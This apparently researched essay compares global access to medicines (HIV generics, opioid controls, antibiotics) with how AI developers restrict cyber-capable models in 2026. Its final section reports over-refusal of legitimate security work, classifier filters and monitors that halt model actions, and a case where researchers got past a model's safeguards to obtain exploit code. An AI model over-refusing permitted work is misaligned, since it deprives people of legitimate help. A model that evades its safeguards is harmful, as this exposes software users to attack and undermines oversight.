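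When India brought back patents on medicines in 2005, its parliament added section 3(d) to the patent law, which bars patents on new forms of a known substance unless they improve its efficacy. The Swiss company Novartis wanted a patent on a crystal form of imatinib, a leukaemia drug it sold as Glivec. It argued that patients absorbed about 30% more of the new form. In *Novartis v. Union of India* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that "efficacy" means the drug's effect on the disease and that Novartis had not shown an improvement. Indian companies could go on selling the drug for about $175 a month, while Novartis charged about $2,600.

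The ruling stopped companies from extending a monopoly by making minor changes to a drug, but it doesn't help patients who need a wholly new molecule, which India must now patent. The test may also be too strict, because under the Court's reading better stability alone does not count as efficacy. As Thai patients knew, a pill that survives a hot climate is a real improvement for someone without a refrigerator.

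### Do weaker patents mean less research?

Drug companies objected that all these measures would give them less reason to develop new medicines. The argument is sound in principle, because a company spends money on research years before it can sell the resulting medicine. How much it matters in practice depends on where companies make their sales.

Margaret Kyle and Anita McGahan, in *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS* (2012), compared drug research across diseases as countries adopted patents. Patents in rich countries were associated with more research, but patents in poor countries brought no increase in research on the diseases most common there. Very poor patients aren't a profitable market, even for a company with a monopoly. In a 2006 study of one family of antibiotics in India, Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia estimated that enforcing patents would have cost the country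 about $305 million a year and earned foreign companies only about $20 million.

Patents seem to affect how soon a drug reaches a country. *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, 2016) followed 642 drugs in 76 countries and found that companies launched them sooner where patent protection was longer. The incentive argument is also stronger for middle-income countries, whose richer patients are a real source of revenue. Cheap copies in poor countries depend on buyers elsewhere paying for the research. If American buyers could import Indian versions at the Indian price, companies would have much less reason to look for the next HIV drug.

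### Licences by agreement and buying in bulk

In 2010 Unitaid, a global health agency, set up the Medicines Patent Pool to obtain voluntary licences. A patent holder licenses a drug to the Pool, which passes the licence on to generic manufacturers that meet its quality conditions. These manufacturers compete to supply the countries listed in the licence, sometimes paying a royalty. The patent holder avoids a public dispute and keeps its profitable markets.

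The Pool's greatest success is dolutegravir, the "D" in TLD. ViiV Healthcare licensed it to the Pool in 2014, less than a year after American regulators approved it. HIV i-Base cites an estimate from the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI) that about 19 million people in low-income countries were taking TLD by 2023.

In *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* (2021), Galasso and Schankerman found that licensing rose sharply when a drug entered the Medicines Patent Pool, but generic sales rose much less. A manufacturer may take a licence covering many countries and then sell in only a few. The patent holder also chooses which countries to leave out. Colombia, which the dolutegravir licence did not cover, issued a compulsory licence for the drug in 2024.

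Donors provided the money through the Global Fund, which governments created in 2002, and PEPFAR, the AIDS programme the United States launched in 2003. At first PEPFAR bought mostly brand-name drugs, because it required drugs to have approval from a strict regulator. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opened a faster approval route for generics intended only for use abroad. Holmes and colleagues reported in 2010 that generics grew from about 15% of PEPFAR's purchases in 2005 to 89% in 2008.

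Large buyers also pushed prices down. By 2004 the Clinton Foundation had negotiated a price of $140 per patient per year with generic companies, when the cheapest combination that had passed WHO's quality checks cost $244. The Global Fund's competitive tenders later cut the price of the HIV drug combination TLD by 25%. In 2025 more than 80 countries ordered $1.02 billion of health products through the Fund's joint purchasing system, according to its *Procurement and Market Shaping* (2026). Manufacturers that can count on such orders can build bigger plants and accept a smaller margin on each pill.

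### The export licence that one country used

The Doha Declaration put off the problem of countries without drug factories. These countries gain nothing from a licence to manufacture, and TRIPS limited what they could import from compulsory licensees abroad, who had to supply mainly their own domestic market. In August 2003 WTO members agreed to an exception. The importing country notifies the WTO of what it needs, and the exporting country issues a licence to make exactly that amount. The drugs must be packaged so that people can tell them apart from the original.

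The system has only ever led to one programme of shipments. Apotex, a Canadian company, had a three-in-one HIV pill ready in 2005 but had to wait for a country to request it. Rwanda did so in July 2007, Canada issued the licence in September, and the first pills left a year later. Apotex sent about 15.6 million tablets in two shipments, enough to treat 21,000 people for a year, and then said it would not go through the procedure again. Bolivia tried to use the system to get a Covid-19 vaccine in 2021 but received no doses.

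Defenders of the system reply that few countries needed it because Indian companies could export older HIV drugs without a licence. That is a fair explanation for the early years, but it is weaker for newer drugs, which have Indian patents. Three years is also too long to wait in an emergency.

### Covid-19 vaccines and the missing know-how

In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed suspending more than thirty provisions of TRIPS for products needed against Covid-19, and more than sixty WTO members eventually endorsed the proposal. Yu recounts that supporters wanted manufacturers to work without fear of lawsuits or seizure of their exports in transit. They also argued that compulsory licences would not transfer the know-how that new factories needed. A waiver would not have transferred it either, unless the companies chose to share it or governments made them.

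Yu notes that neither version of the proposal mentioned human rights. He doubts human rights arguments could have settled the hardest question, which was whether to put scarce resources into vaccines for new variants or into vaccinating as many people as possible with existing ones.

The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, but Britain, Switzerland and the EU resisted. In June 2022 WTO members adopted a much narrower decision, which let developing countries license the production of Covid-19 vaccines and export them more freely for five years. By then the world had more doses than it could use, and members never agreed to extend the decision to tests and treatments.

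Moderna had already provided a partial test of whether patents were the obstacle. In October 2020 it promised not to enforce its Covid-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, and no manufacturer brought a copy to market in time to matter. A competent chemist can analyse and reproduce a small-molecule drug like those in HIV pills. Making an mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions in tiny fat droplets, takes specialised equipment and many details that companies keep secret. Afrigen, a South African firm working with WHO, copied Moderna's vaccine without the company's help by early 2022, but only at laboratory scale, which was still far from mass production. The test was partial because other companies held relevant patents and Moderna could end its promise.

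AstraZeneca shared its vaccine know-how with the Serum Institute of India, which made more than a billion doses in 2021. But that spring, India stopped most vaccine exports for several months to deal with its own outbreak, and African countries that had relied on those doses went without. Aspen, a South African manufacturer, obtained a licence in 2022 to sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under its own brand but received no orders. Governments later turned to a different bargain, in which countries share pathogen samples in return for vaccines.

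### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, from the American company Gilead Sciences, prevents HIV with two injections a year and was 96% to 100% effective in major trials. Its US list price is $28,218 a year. In October 2024, before any regulator had approved the drug for prevention, Gilead gave six generic manufacturers royalty-free licences to supply 120 low- and middle-income countries. It licensed them directly rather than through the Medicines Patent Pool. The Access to Medicine Foundation, which monitors drug companies, notes that Gilead also transferred the technology.

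The licences alone did not set a low price. In September 2025 Unitaid, CHAI and the South African research institute Wits RHI announced that they would give the Indian company Dr. Reddy's financial, technical and regulatory help in return for a price of $40 a year. The Gates Foundation's similar agreement with another Indian company, Hetero, included "upfront funding and volume guarantees", according to Health Policy Watch's *Support for Indian Manufacturers to Produce Cheap Generics of HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug*.

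On 2 November 2026 the FDA approved Dr. Reddy's generic lenacapavir for use abroad, through the route it had opened for PEPFAR. This was 16 months after the original's approval, according to Unitaid's *U.S. FDA approves first generic injectable lenacapavir for HIV prevention* (2026). New medicines have often taken a decade or more to become widely available in poorer countries.

In the meantime, Gilead was the only supplier, and demand exceeded its supply, according to ABC News' *Approval of cheap version of HIV-prevention shot raises hopes in low-income countries* (2026). The Global Fund and PEPFAR had arranged to supply two million people through 2028, and in April 2026 the Global Fund said it would expand its agreement to reach three million. At a conference in July, a Gilead vice president predicted that 600,000 people would be using the drug by the end of the year.

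The licences exclude much of Latin America. Royo Gual (2026) reports in *Lenacapavir, the revolutionary HIV drug, still hasn’t reached Latin America* that people in Brazil, Mexico and Peru took part in the trials but that their countries cannot buy the generic. Protesters in Rio de Janeiro carried signs reading "Tested in Brazil, denied to Brazilians". Brazil made cheap HIV drugs in the 1990s because the drugs were not patented there, but to get lenacapavir it must now bargain with Gilead or override a patent. In a statement carried in allAfrica's *Gilead, Governments Must Make HIV Prevention Medicine More Accessible* (2026), MSF urged governments to step in if Gilead would not act.

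In September 2026 Gilead reached an agreement with the Pan American Health Organization that could help 14 excluded countries. In *A pathway is not access* (2026), Make Medicines Affordable, a campaign run by people living with HIV and their allies, called for more transparency about the agreement. On the same day Gilead (2026) announced that it had widened the scope of its six licences as part of its plans for a once-yearly version still under investigation.

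Even the 120 licensed countries may struggle to get the tablets needed to start people on the injections. Each person must take four over the first two days. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) warns that generic companies are reluctant to make the tablets because each person needs them only once. One manufacturer told campaigners that it expected others to supply them, and Gilead said the companies it had licensed were now responsible. Unitaid's agreement caps the price of the tablets at $17, but that won't help if no company has any to sell. The campaigners fear that in 2027 clinics will have injections in storage but no approved way to start new patients on them.

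Money is also short. CHAI's head of HIV work says that 20 million people need this kind of preventive medicine. At $40 per person per year, the injections alone would cost $800 million a year. Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations* reports that the Global Fund has $10.78 billion in country grants for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria combined for 2026 to 2028, its lowest allocation since the 2020 cycle. Supplying lenacapavir to everyone who needs it would take more than a fifth of that over the three years.

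### What did the work?

Generic competition did the most to lower the price of HIV drugs. Cipla offered them for $350 without a court order and before any donor had offered to pay for millions of patients. It could do so because Indian law let it copy the drugs, so the decisive policy was one India had adopted about a decade before doctors first recognised AIDS. TRIPS has since closed that route for new drugs, which is why generic manufacturers needed Gilead's consent to make lenacapavir.

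Litigation worked best against a government that already had the means to act. The Constitutional Court could order clinics to use a free drug, but a similar order would have achieved little in a country that could not afford treatment. The companies' lawsuit against South Africa mattered mostly because its public failure made later governments less afraid to use compulsory licences, although Thailand still faced consequences for doing so.

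Low prices led to treatment because donors paid for the drugs. UNAIDS counted 31.6 million people on HIV drugs in 2024, most of them in countries where many families could not afford even a $100 generic on their own. Donor funding is also the least secure part of the achievement because, unlike the expiry of a patent, it has to be renewed every few years.

How much know-how mattered depended on the product. Indian chemists worked out how to make HIV pills on their own, while vaccine manufacturers without the originator's help fell years behind. But not every country needed the know-how for its patients to get treatment. In 2025 the Global Fund bought a first-line HIV treatment made in Africa for the first time, getting enough from a Kenyan company to treat 72,000 people a year in Mozambique (Global Fund, 2025). By then, millions of Africans had relied on imported pills for two decades.

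## What happened when the medicine itself could do harm?

A clinic that orders too many HIV pills wastes money but endangers hardly anyone. The campaign for cheap generics is therefore a poor guide to sharing things that can hurt people other than the buyer. Opioid painkillers and antibiotics are closer comparisons. Someone dying of cancer may need morphine, but a relative can take or sell the same tablets, and careless prescribing can leave thousands of people addicted. Antibiotics cure infections, but each course also helps resistant bacteria survive and spread, sometimes to people who never took the drug.

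### A permit for every shipment

The main treaty on opioids is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which 186 states had joined in its amended form by November 2024. In its preamble (Tractatenblad, 1962), the parties recognise that the medical use of narcotic drugs is "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering" and that they must make adequate provision for it. They also call addiction "a serious evil" and accept a duty to combat it.

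The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), thirteen experts elected by a UN council, supervises the system. Suppose that hospitals in a country with no drug factory will need morphine next year. According to the report for 2024 by INCB, the supply works like this:

1. The government estimates how much the country will need and sends the figure to the Board. Once the Board confirms it, the estimate becomes the basis for a limit on what the country may make and import.
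2. For each shipment, the government issues an import authorisation.
3. The exporting country checks that this document is genuine and that the shipment fits within the importing country's estimates, and then issues an export authorisation.
4. Both governments report their trade every quarter, and their manufacture, consumption and stocks every year. The Board compares the figures and asks about any that don't match.

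Even before the treaty, governments had to submit estimates under a 1931 convention, according to the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*. A government that runs short can raise its limit by sending a supplementary estimate during the year. When a government sends no estimate, the Board makes one for it, as it did for 33 countries in 2024.

But the treaty does more to prevent excess than shortage. Under Article 21, if exports to a country exceed its estimates, the Board can notify the other parties, which must then stop further shipments for the year unless the estimate is revised or the sick urgently need treatment. The treaty has no comparable step for when a government asks for far too little. Article 39 also lets states adopt stricter controls than the treaty requires, and many have.

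*International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (UN Information Service, 2026), a press release on the Board's latest report, describes the diversion of legally produced drugs into illegal channels as "very low". The Board is judging its own system, which tracks a drug only part of the way to the patient. Under the treaty's definitions, reproduced by the online law library AustLII, a drug counts as "consumed" once someone has supplied it for retail distribution, medical use or research. The treaty's statistics therefore count a tablet as consumed even if it goes from a pharmacy to a dealer.

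### Who gets the morphine?

The fullest attempt to measure the shortage is *Alleviating the access abyss in palliative care and pain relief* (Knaul, Farmer and colleagues, 2017), the report of a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*. The commission identified 20 health conditions, including cancer, HIV and dementia, that cause most of the severe suffering among people with life-threatening or life-limiting illness. For each, it estimated how many patients need an opioid for pain or breathlessness, for how many days, and how much morphine would relieve them. It then compared this need with the opioids that governments had reported to the Board, converted into equivalent amounts of morphine and averaged over 2010 to 2013.

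In those years the world distributed 298.5 tonnes annually. High-income countries received 287.7 tonnes and low-income countries 0.1 tonnes, or 0.03%.

| Place | Opioids per patient in need of palliative care, mg a year | Share of estimated need |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 68,194 | 3,090% |
| United States | 55,704 | 3,150% |
| Western Europe | 18,316 | 870% |
| Mexico | 562 | 36% |
| China | 314 | 16% |
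| Uganda | 53 | 11% |
| India | 43 | 4% |
| Haiti | 5.3 | 0.8% |
| Nigeria | 0.8 | 0.2% |

The percentages make poor countries look better supplied than they were, for two reasons. The supply figures include opioids for surgery, injuries and other pain, while the need covers only the 20 conditions, so a country at 100% could still be leaving dying patients without relief. The supply figures also count drugs delivered to hospitals and pharmacies, some of which may not have been used.

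More recent figures show some improvement. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Opioids for Medical Use* reports that the supply of medical opioids per person rose by 263% in low- and middle-income countries between 2015 and 2024, and fell by 15% in high-income countries. Poorer countries still had less than 6% as much per person as high-income countries. *Half a Million Dead, One in Twelve Treated* (Anderson, 2026) reports from the same UN data that West and Central Africa had 25 standard daily doses per million people, compared with nearly 18,000 in high-income countries.

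The increase may also overstate the gain for people in severe pain, because the totals include opioid preparations often used in cough syrup. UNODC's *Opioids for medical use* reports that, worldwide, drugs used only for moderate to severe pain made up 29% of consumption in 2024, and that their availability had fallen by a third since 2012. The Board classes fewer than 100 daily doses per million people as "very inadequate". In 2023 Africa averaged 42 and South Asia 43.

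Scarcity does not explain this, since INCB (2026) finds enough raw material. The report also suggests that some governments' estimates don't reflect what their patients need. Only 18% of the morphine made in 2023 went directly to patients, and manufacturers turned most of the rest into other drugs, mainly codeine. Money explains only part of it. Knaul and colleagues calculated that filling the world's shortfall would cost about $145 million a year if every country could buy at the lowest retail prices that some rich countries pay. But small buyers often pay much more, and manufacturers see little profit in a cheap drug whose patent expired long ago.

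Hospitals order little morphine largely out of fear. Doctors who have never prescribed it worry about addicting their patients, and officials worry about theft. The ministry then bases next year's estimate on this year's orders, so the country appears to need very little morphine.

### The American overdose epidemic

The fear has a real basis, most obviously in the United States. In 1996 Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, and marketed it intensively for chronic pain. People thought it was safe partly because they mistakenly believed that slow-release tablets would deter misuse. Sales of prescription opioids nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2014. Knaul and colleagues cite an estimate that office-based doctors prescribed opioids to one in five patients with non-cancer pain. In 2014 about 28,000 people died of overdoses involving prescription or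 illegal opioids, and between 2000 and 2015 such deaths rose by 137%.

Most of the later deaths did not involve a prescription. *Towards opioid access without excess* (Rosa, Knaul and colleagues, 2025) describes an epidemic that began with expanded prescribing in the 1990s, with a second wave driven by illegal heroin and fentanyl. Anderson puts overdose deaths from all drugs at roughly 110,000 at the 2023 peak. Deaths involving fentanyl and similar drugs fell by more than a third in 2024, which UNODC's researchers attribute to a shrinking supply, wider access to the antidote naloxone and more treatment.

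The fentanyl years are connected to the earlier wave of prescription opioid misuse, though defenders of wide access sometimes treat them as a separate problem. In 2010 Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush and inject. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula later found that heroin deaths then rose fastest in the states where people had misused OxyContin most. Loose supply had left many people dependent, and when the pills became harder to misuse, some of them switched to more dangerous drugs. Tightening the rules late therefore could not fully undo the harm, and it also added to it.

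The treaty did little to prevent any of this, because the US government estimated its own needs and prescribed use counted as medical. The US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets national production quotas, allowed the oxycodone quota to rise by roughly 400% between 2002 and 2013, according to a 2019 review by the Justice Department's inspector general. Worldwide oxycodone production peaked at 138 tonnes in 2013 and had fallen to 85 tonnes by 2023.

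A much more modest rule seems to have worked better. When OxyContin came out, five states, including California, New York and Texas, required doctors to write opioid prescriptions on triplicate forms. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to a state agency. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2022), by Alpert, Powell and two colleagues, uses unsealed court documents to show that Purdue saw these forms as an obstacle to sales and probably marketed less in those states. In the years after its launch, OxyContin distribution was more than 50% lower there than in other states. The five states started with higher overdose death rates than the rest of the country, but their rates grew much more slowly over the next twenty years. The forms did not forbid anything, but they made careless prescribing slightly inconvenient and easier for the state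 to trace, which was apparently enough to change where the company sent its sales staff.

Western Europe's experience also suggests that quantity alone did not cause the American opioid epidemic. It had nearly nine times as much opioid medicine as its palliative patients needed, but no epidemic on the American scale. It seems to have mattered more which patients received the drugs, for how long, and whether a company with a financial interest was persuading their doctors.

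Poorer countries also have an opioid misuse problem, although generous prescribing did not cause it. A UNODC epidemiologist writes in a message to an online health forum, *Opioid drugs (56) Drivers of opioid use disorders in LMICs* (Niaz, 2026), that people in West Africa misuse tramadol, a weaker opioid, mostly from trafficked tablets of about 250 mg, when the highest approved dose is 100 mg. Tramadol is not controlled under the Single Convention. This suggests that there is demand for opioids to misuse even in countries where hospitals have almost no morphine, so governments there have good reason to keep some controls. It also suggests that withholding morphine from cancer patients does little to reduce that demand.

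### Morphine in Kerala

India produced almost 98% of the world's legal opium in 2023, yet for decades most Indians with cancer could not get morphine. The shortage followed a 1985 narcotics law with a ten-year minimum prison sentence for many offences. Hospitals needed several licences, often from different departments, and one could expire before the next arrived. Medical use of morphine fell by about 97%, to 18 kg nationwide in 1997. *Oral Morphine Use in South India* reports that more than a million Indians are diagnosed with cancer each year, most at an advanced stage, when up to 80% of patients develop significant pain.

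M. R. Rajagopal, a doctor who helped found a palliative care clinic in Calicut, in the southern state of Kerala, recalls a man with lung cancer who looked at himself in disbelief when morphine took away his pain. When the man came back a month later, the clinic had run out of morphine. He told Rajagopal that if there were still no tablets the following Wednesday, he would hang himself from a tree outside the window.

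Indian doctors worked with researchers at the University of Wisconsin on a simpler rule, which the central government recommended to the states in 1998. It let an institution with a trained doctor stock morphine without the separate licences once the state's drugs controller had approved it. Kerala was among the first states to adopt the rule. Volunteers there built a home-care network, and *Pain Management and Use of Opioids in Pediatric Oncology in India* attributes the network's success to media campaigns, community support, training and a 2008 state policy that put palliative care into the public health system. Knaul and colleagues report that clinics in Kerala no longer run out of morphine.

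In *Medical use, misuse, and diversion of opioids in India* (2001), Rajagopal and two Wisconsin researchers described 1,723 patients whom the Calicut clinic had treated with oral morphine over two years, many of them at home. They found no case of misuse or diversion. This is encouraging, but Rajagopal was reporting on his own clinic, there was no comparison group, and its staff might never have learned of a few missing tablets. Knaul and colleagues, who include Rajagopal, concede that nobody has formally evaluated the programmes in Kerala, Uganda or Costa Rica that they cite as successes.

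The programme's design is also somewhat reassuring. Most of its patients were seriously ill, the clinic knew their families, and cheap oral morphine has very little street value, according to Rosa and colleagues. Kerala is therefore decent evidence that a poor region can treat dying people without starting an opioid epidemic. The American epidemic began with long-term prescribing for back pain, which Kerala's experience doesn't cover.

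### Antibiotics

Antibiotic use promotes resistance, which may harm people in another country years later. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (*The Lancet*, 2024) estimated that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, counting only people who would have survived if the same infection had been treatable with the usual drugs. But people also die because they get no antibiotics at all. Laxminarayan and colleagues estimated in *Access to effective antimicrobials* (2016) that giving antibiotics to every child under five who has pneumonia would prevent about 445,000 deaths a year across 101 countries. Total deaths from lack of access must be considerably higher, since that estimate covers only one disease in one age group.

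A single rule for all antibiotics would therefore lead to deaths, whether it was strict or lax. Since 2017 WHO has sorted antibiotics into groups. The Access group contains drugs such as amoxicillin that are first choices for common infections and carry a lower risk of resistance. Clinics everywhere should have them. Watch drugs, such as ciprofloxacin, carry a higher risk, and doctors should use them only for particular infections. The Reserve group, which includes colistin, is for infections that resist almost everything else. In 2024 the UN General Assembly set a target for at least 70% of the antibiotics people take worldwide to come from the Access group by 2030.

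The groups are guidance, so they don't stop a shop from selling Watch drugs without a prescription or supply Reserve drugs to a hospital that can't afford them. Holding a medicine back for the patients who most need it helps only if they then get it. Researchers at GARDP, a non-profit antibiotic developer, estimated in 2025 that only about 7% of patients with certain highly resistant infections in eight low- and middle-income countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya, received an appropriate drug.

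### Why nobody notices a shortage

When drug controls are too loose, people die of overdoses, and a coroner may name the drug on the death certificate. But if a cancer patient dies in great pain because controls are too strict, the certificate lists only the cancer. The usual measures of health also largely miss this pain, because they mostly count years of life and ability to function, and a week of pain relief before death adds almost nothing to either.

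The people who go without pain relief are also badly placed to complain. HIV patients who got treatment lived to campaign for others, but many who need morphine are too weak to protest and soon die. Most live in poor countries, far from where research happens. Rosa and colleagues report that about 90% of the literature on opioid medicines concerns misuse and addiction, while 10% concerns the lack of access.

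Officials have their own reasons to be cautious, because they will have to explain a shipment they approved if it ends up on the street, while nobody asks about one that no hospital dared to order. A company that vets users of an AI model is in a similar position. It learns about abuse by people it admitted, but seldom about the work that people it refused would have done. Even the Board, which regularly urges governments to supply more morphine, publishes how much countries consume but does not estimate how much their patients need. Clark, Crowther and colleagues (2022) point out in *Calculating worldwide needs for morphine for pain in advanced cancer* that readers therefore cannot tell what share of the need countries are meeting, even when consumption rises.

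The reforms that helped most kept the treaty's controls and made it easier for patients to get the drug. India's parliament made the single licence national law in 2014. Uganda, which has few doctors, changed its rules in 2004 so that specially trained nurses could prescribe morphine. A hospice there uses imported powder to make a cheap liquid that patients get free. The Board promotes simplified procedures for wars and disasters, when a hospital cannot wait for two governments to exchange permits.

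None of these changes was enough alone. Around 2012, eight years after nurses in Uganda began prescribing, the country still had only 11% of the opioids its palliative patients needed. *Situational analysis of the quality of palliative care services across India* found that more than 80% of the centres it covered could not guarantee an uninterrupted supply of oral morphine. Once the law allows a hospital to stock a drug, somebody still has to order it, pay for it and teach the staff to use it. After decades of strict control, few people there may know how.

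## How are dangerous AI capabilities restricted now, and who loses access?

A company that hosts an AI model can check every request, so it can open the model to the public and still block particular uses. It can also reserve a less restricted version for vetted users and give people access to a new model one group at a time.

### Filters on public models

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes which cybersecurity requests the company's classifiers block. Some are plainly dangerous, such as building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). Others are ambiguous, such as looking for flaws in a program, which an engineer might do to repair it. Anthropic also deliberately blocks a "safety margin"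 of requests that are probably harmless, because a filter that stopped only obvious attacks would miss disguised ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour, and those reported for Fable 5 by the end of June unblocked little beyond the margin. The company worries most about a universal jailbreak, which would unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and it expects someone to find one eventually.

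When a classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that this also happens to some biology and chemistry requests. A virologist may therefore still get an answer, but from a less capable model than a novelist would use.

OpenAI uses similar methods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Another monitor checks for unauthorised actions by the model itself and can stop a task halfway. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful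 cyber tools* (2026) notes that a person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action, but that if software is connected directly to the model, the task stops.

Restrictions on dangerous capabilities heavily affect security workers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

### Project Glasswing

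In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company thought no existing safeguard was sufficient for a public release. It gave the model to a small group instead. The company's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic itself: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

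By June the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers. It chose organisations whose software an attacker could use to do catastrophic harm, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

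This is a sensible way to protect the most people with a limited number of places, but it disadvantages small countries. The health service of a country with five million people could lose every record and still fall far short of 100 million. Such a service might benefit indirectly if its software supplier is a partner, as Epic's customers did, but nobody would examine the systems it built itself.

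Anthropic agreed that the group was too small. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If that means at least 200,000, the 200 or so organisations in the project were at most about one in a thousand of those who would need access.

### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and in April announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI writes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria for access, such as identity checks, which it would automate over time.

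The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as checking code and analysing malicious software. Red also covers authorised attacks, in which a security team breaks into its own systems to see whether a flaw is real. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced security requests, such as developing chains of exploits or bypassing a login.

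| Version (August 2026) | Who can use it | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | General users | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with few exceptions | 95.0% |

OpenAI chose the riskiest kinds of request for this test, so the table understates what Blue does for everyday work. But it shows that for the hardest jobs, passing the first identity check gains a user almost nothing. An independent researcher who needs the Red version can't apply for it, because OpenAI accepts applications only from organisations.

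Individuals who want Blue must be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity and buy a physical security key. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This last factor is hard to call objective, and it probably favours a well-known security firm over the only IT worker at a rural clinic. OpenAI has made some effort to correct this. Its *Daybreak for frontline defenders* offers access to local governments, community banks, non-profits and others with few security resources, and says the company intends to extend this to partner countries.

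### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release gives defenders time to repair flaws before the public, and therefore attackers, can use the same model. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April and followed it with the filtered Fable 5 on 9 June. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and released the model on 3 September. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

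The later stages of access don't always arrive on time. On 1 September, OpenAI said Daybreak Blue users would get Astra's advanced security functions after a small group of testers. Its rules now cover a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but Blue users still have only the standard version of both models. Biologists are in a similar position with Anthropic, which limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

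### Who complained of exclusion?

The loudest complaints about access to Mythos Preview came from European bank regulators. In late April Germany's central bank called on the EU to demand access, The Next Web reports, arguing that banks without the model could not realistically test their defences against an attacker who had it. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, complained that British banks lacked access too, according to IEP Bocconi's *AI’s Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank confirmed that euro area banks had no access but said this was "no excuse for inertia", Startmag reports.

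JPMorganChase was a launch partner, so its European competitors had a commercial grievance as well as a security one. Their argument was still good, because banks on both sides of the Atlantic face the same attackers and their customers have as much to lose. By 1 June Anthropic had decided to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

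Central banks can get a developer's attention, but smaller organisations that it turns away, or that never apply, are much less likely to appear in the news.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review system for advanced models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early use. The order explicitly barred mandatory licences, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, carried by the Miami Herald).

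On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The rule applied to foreigners living in the United States, except lawful permanent residents, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance.

Anthropic had no reliable way that evening to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It left its other models running.

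Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The letter gave no details. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an intruder could exploit the flaw.

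In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but called the order a mistake. The company said it had received only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that no company can make a model perfectly resistant, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

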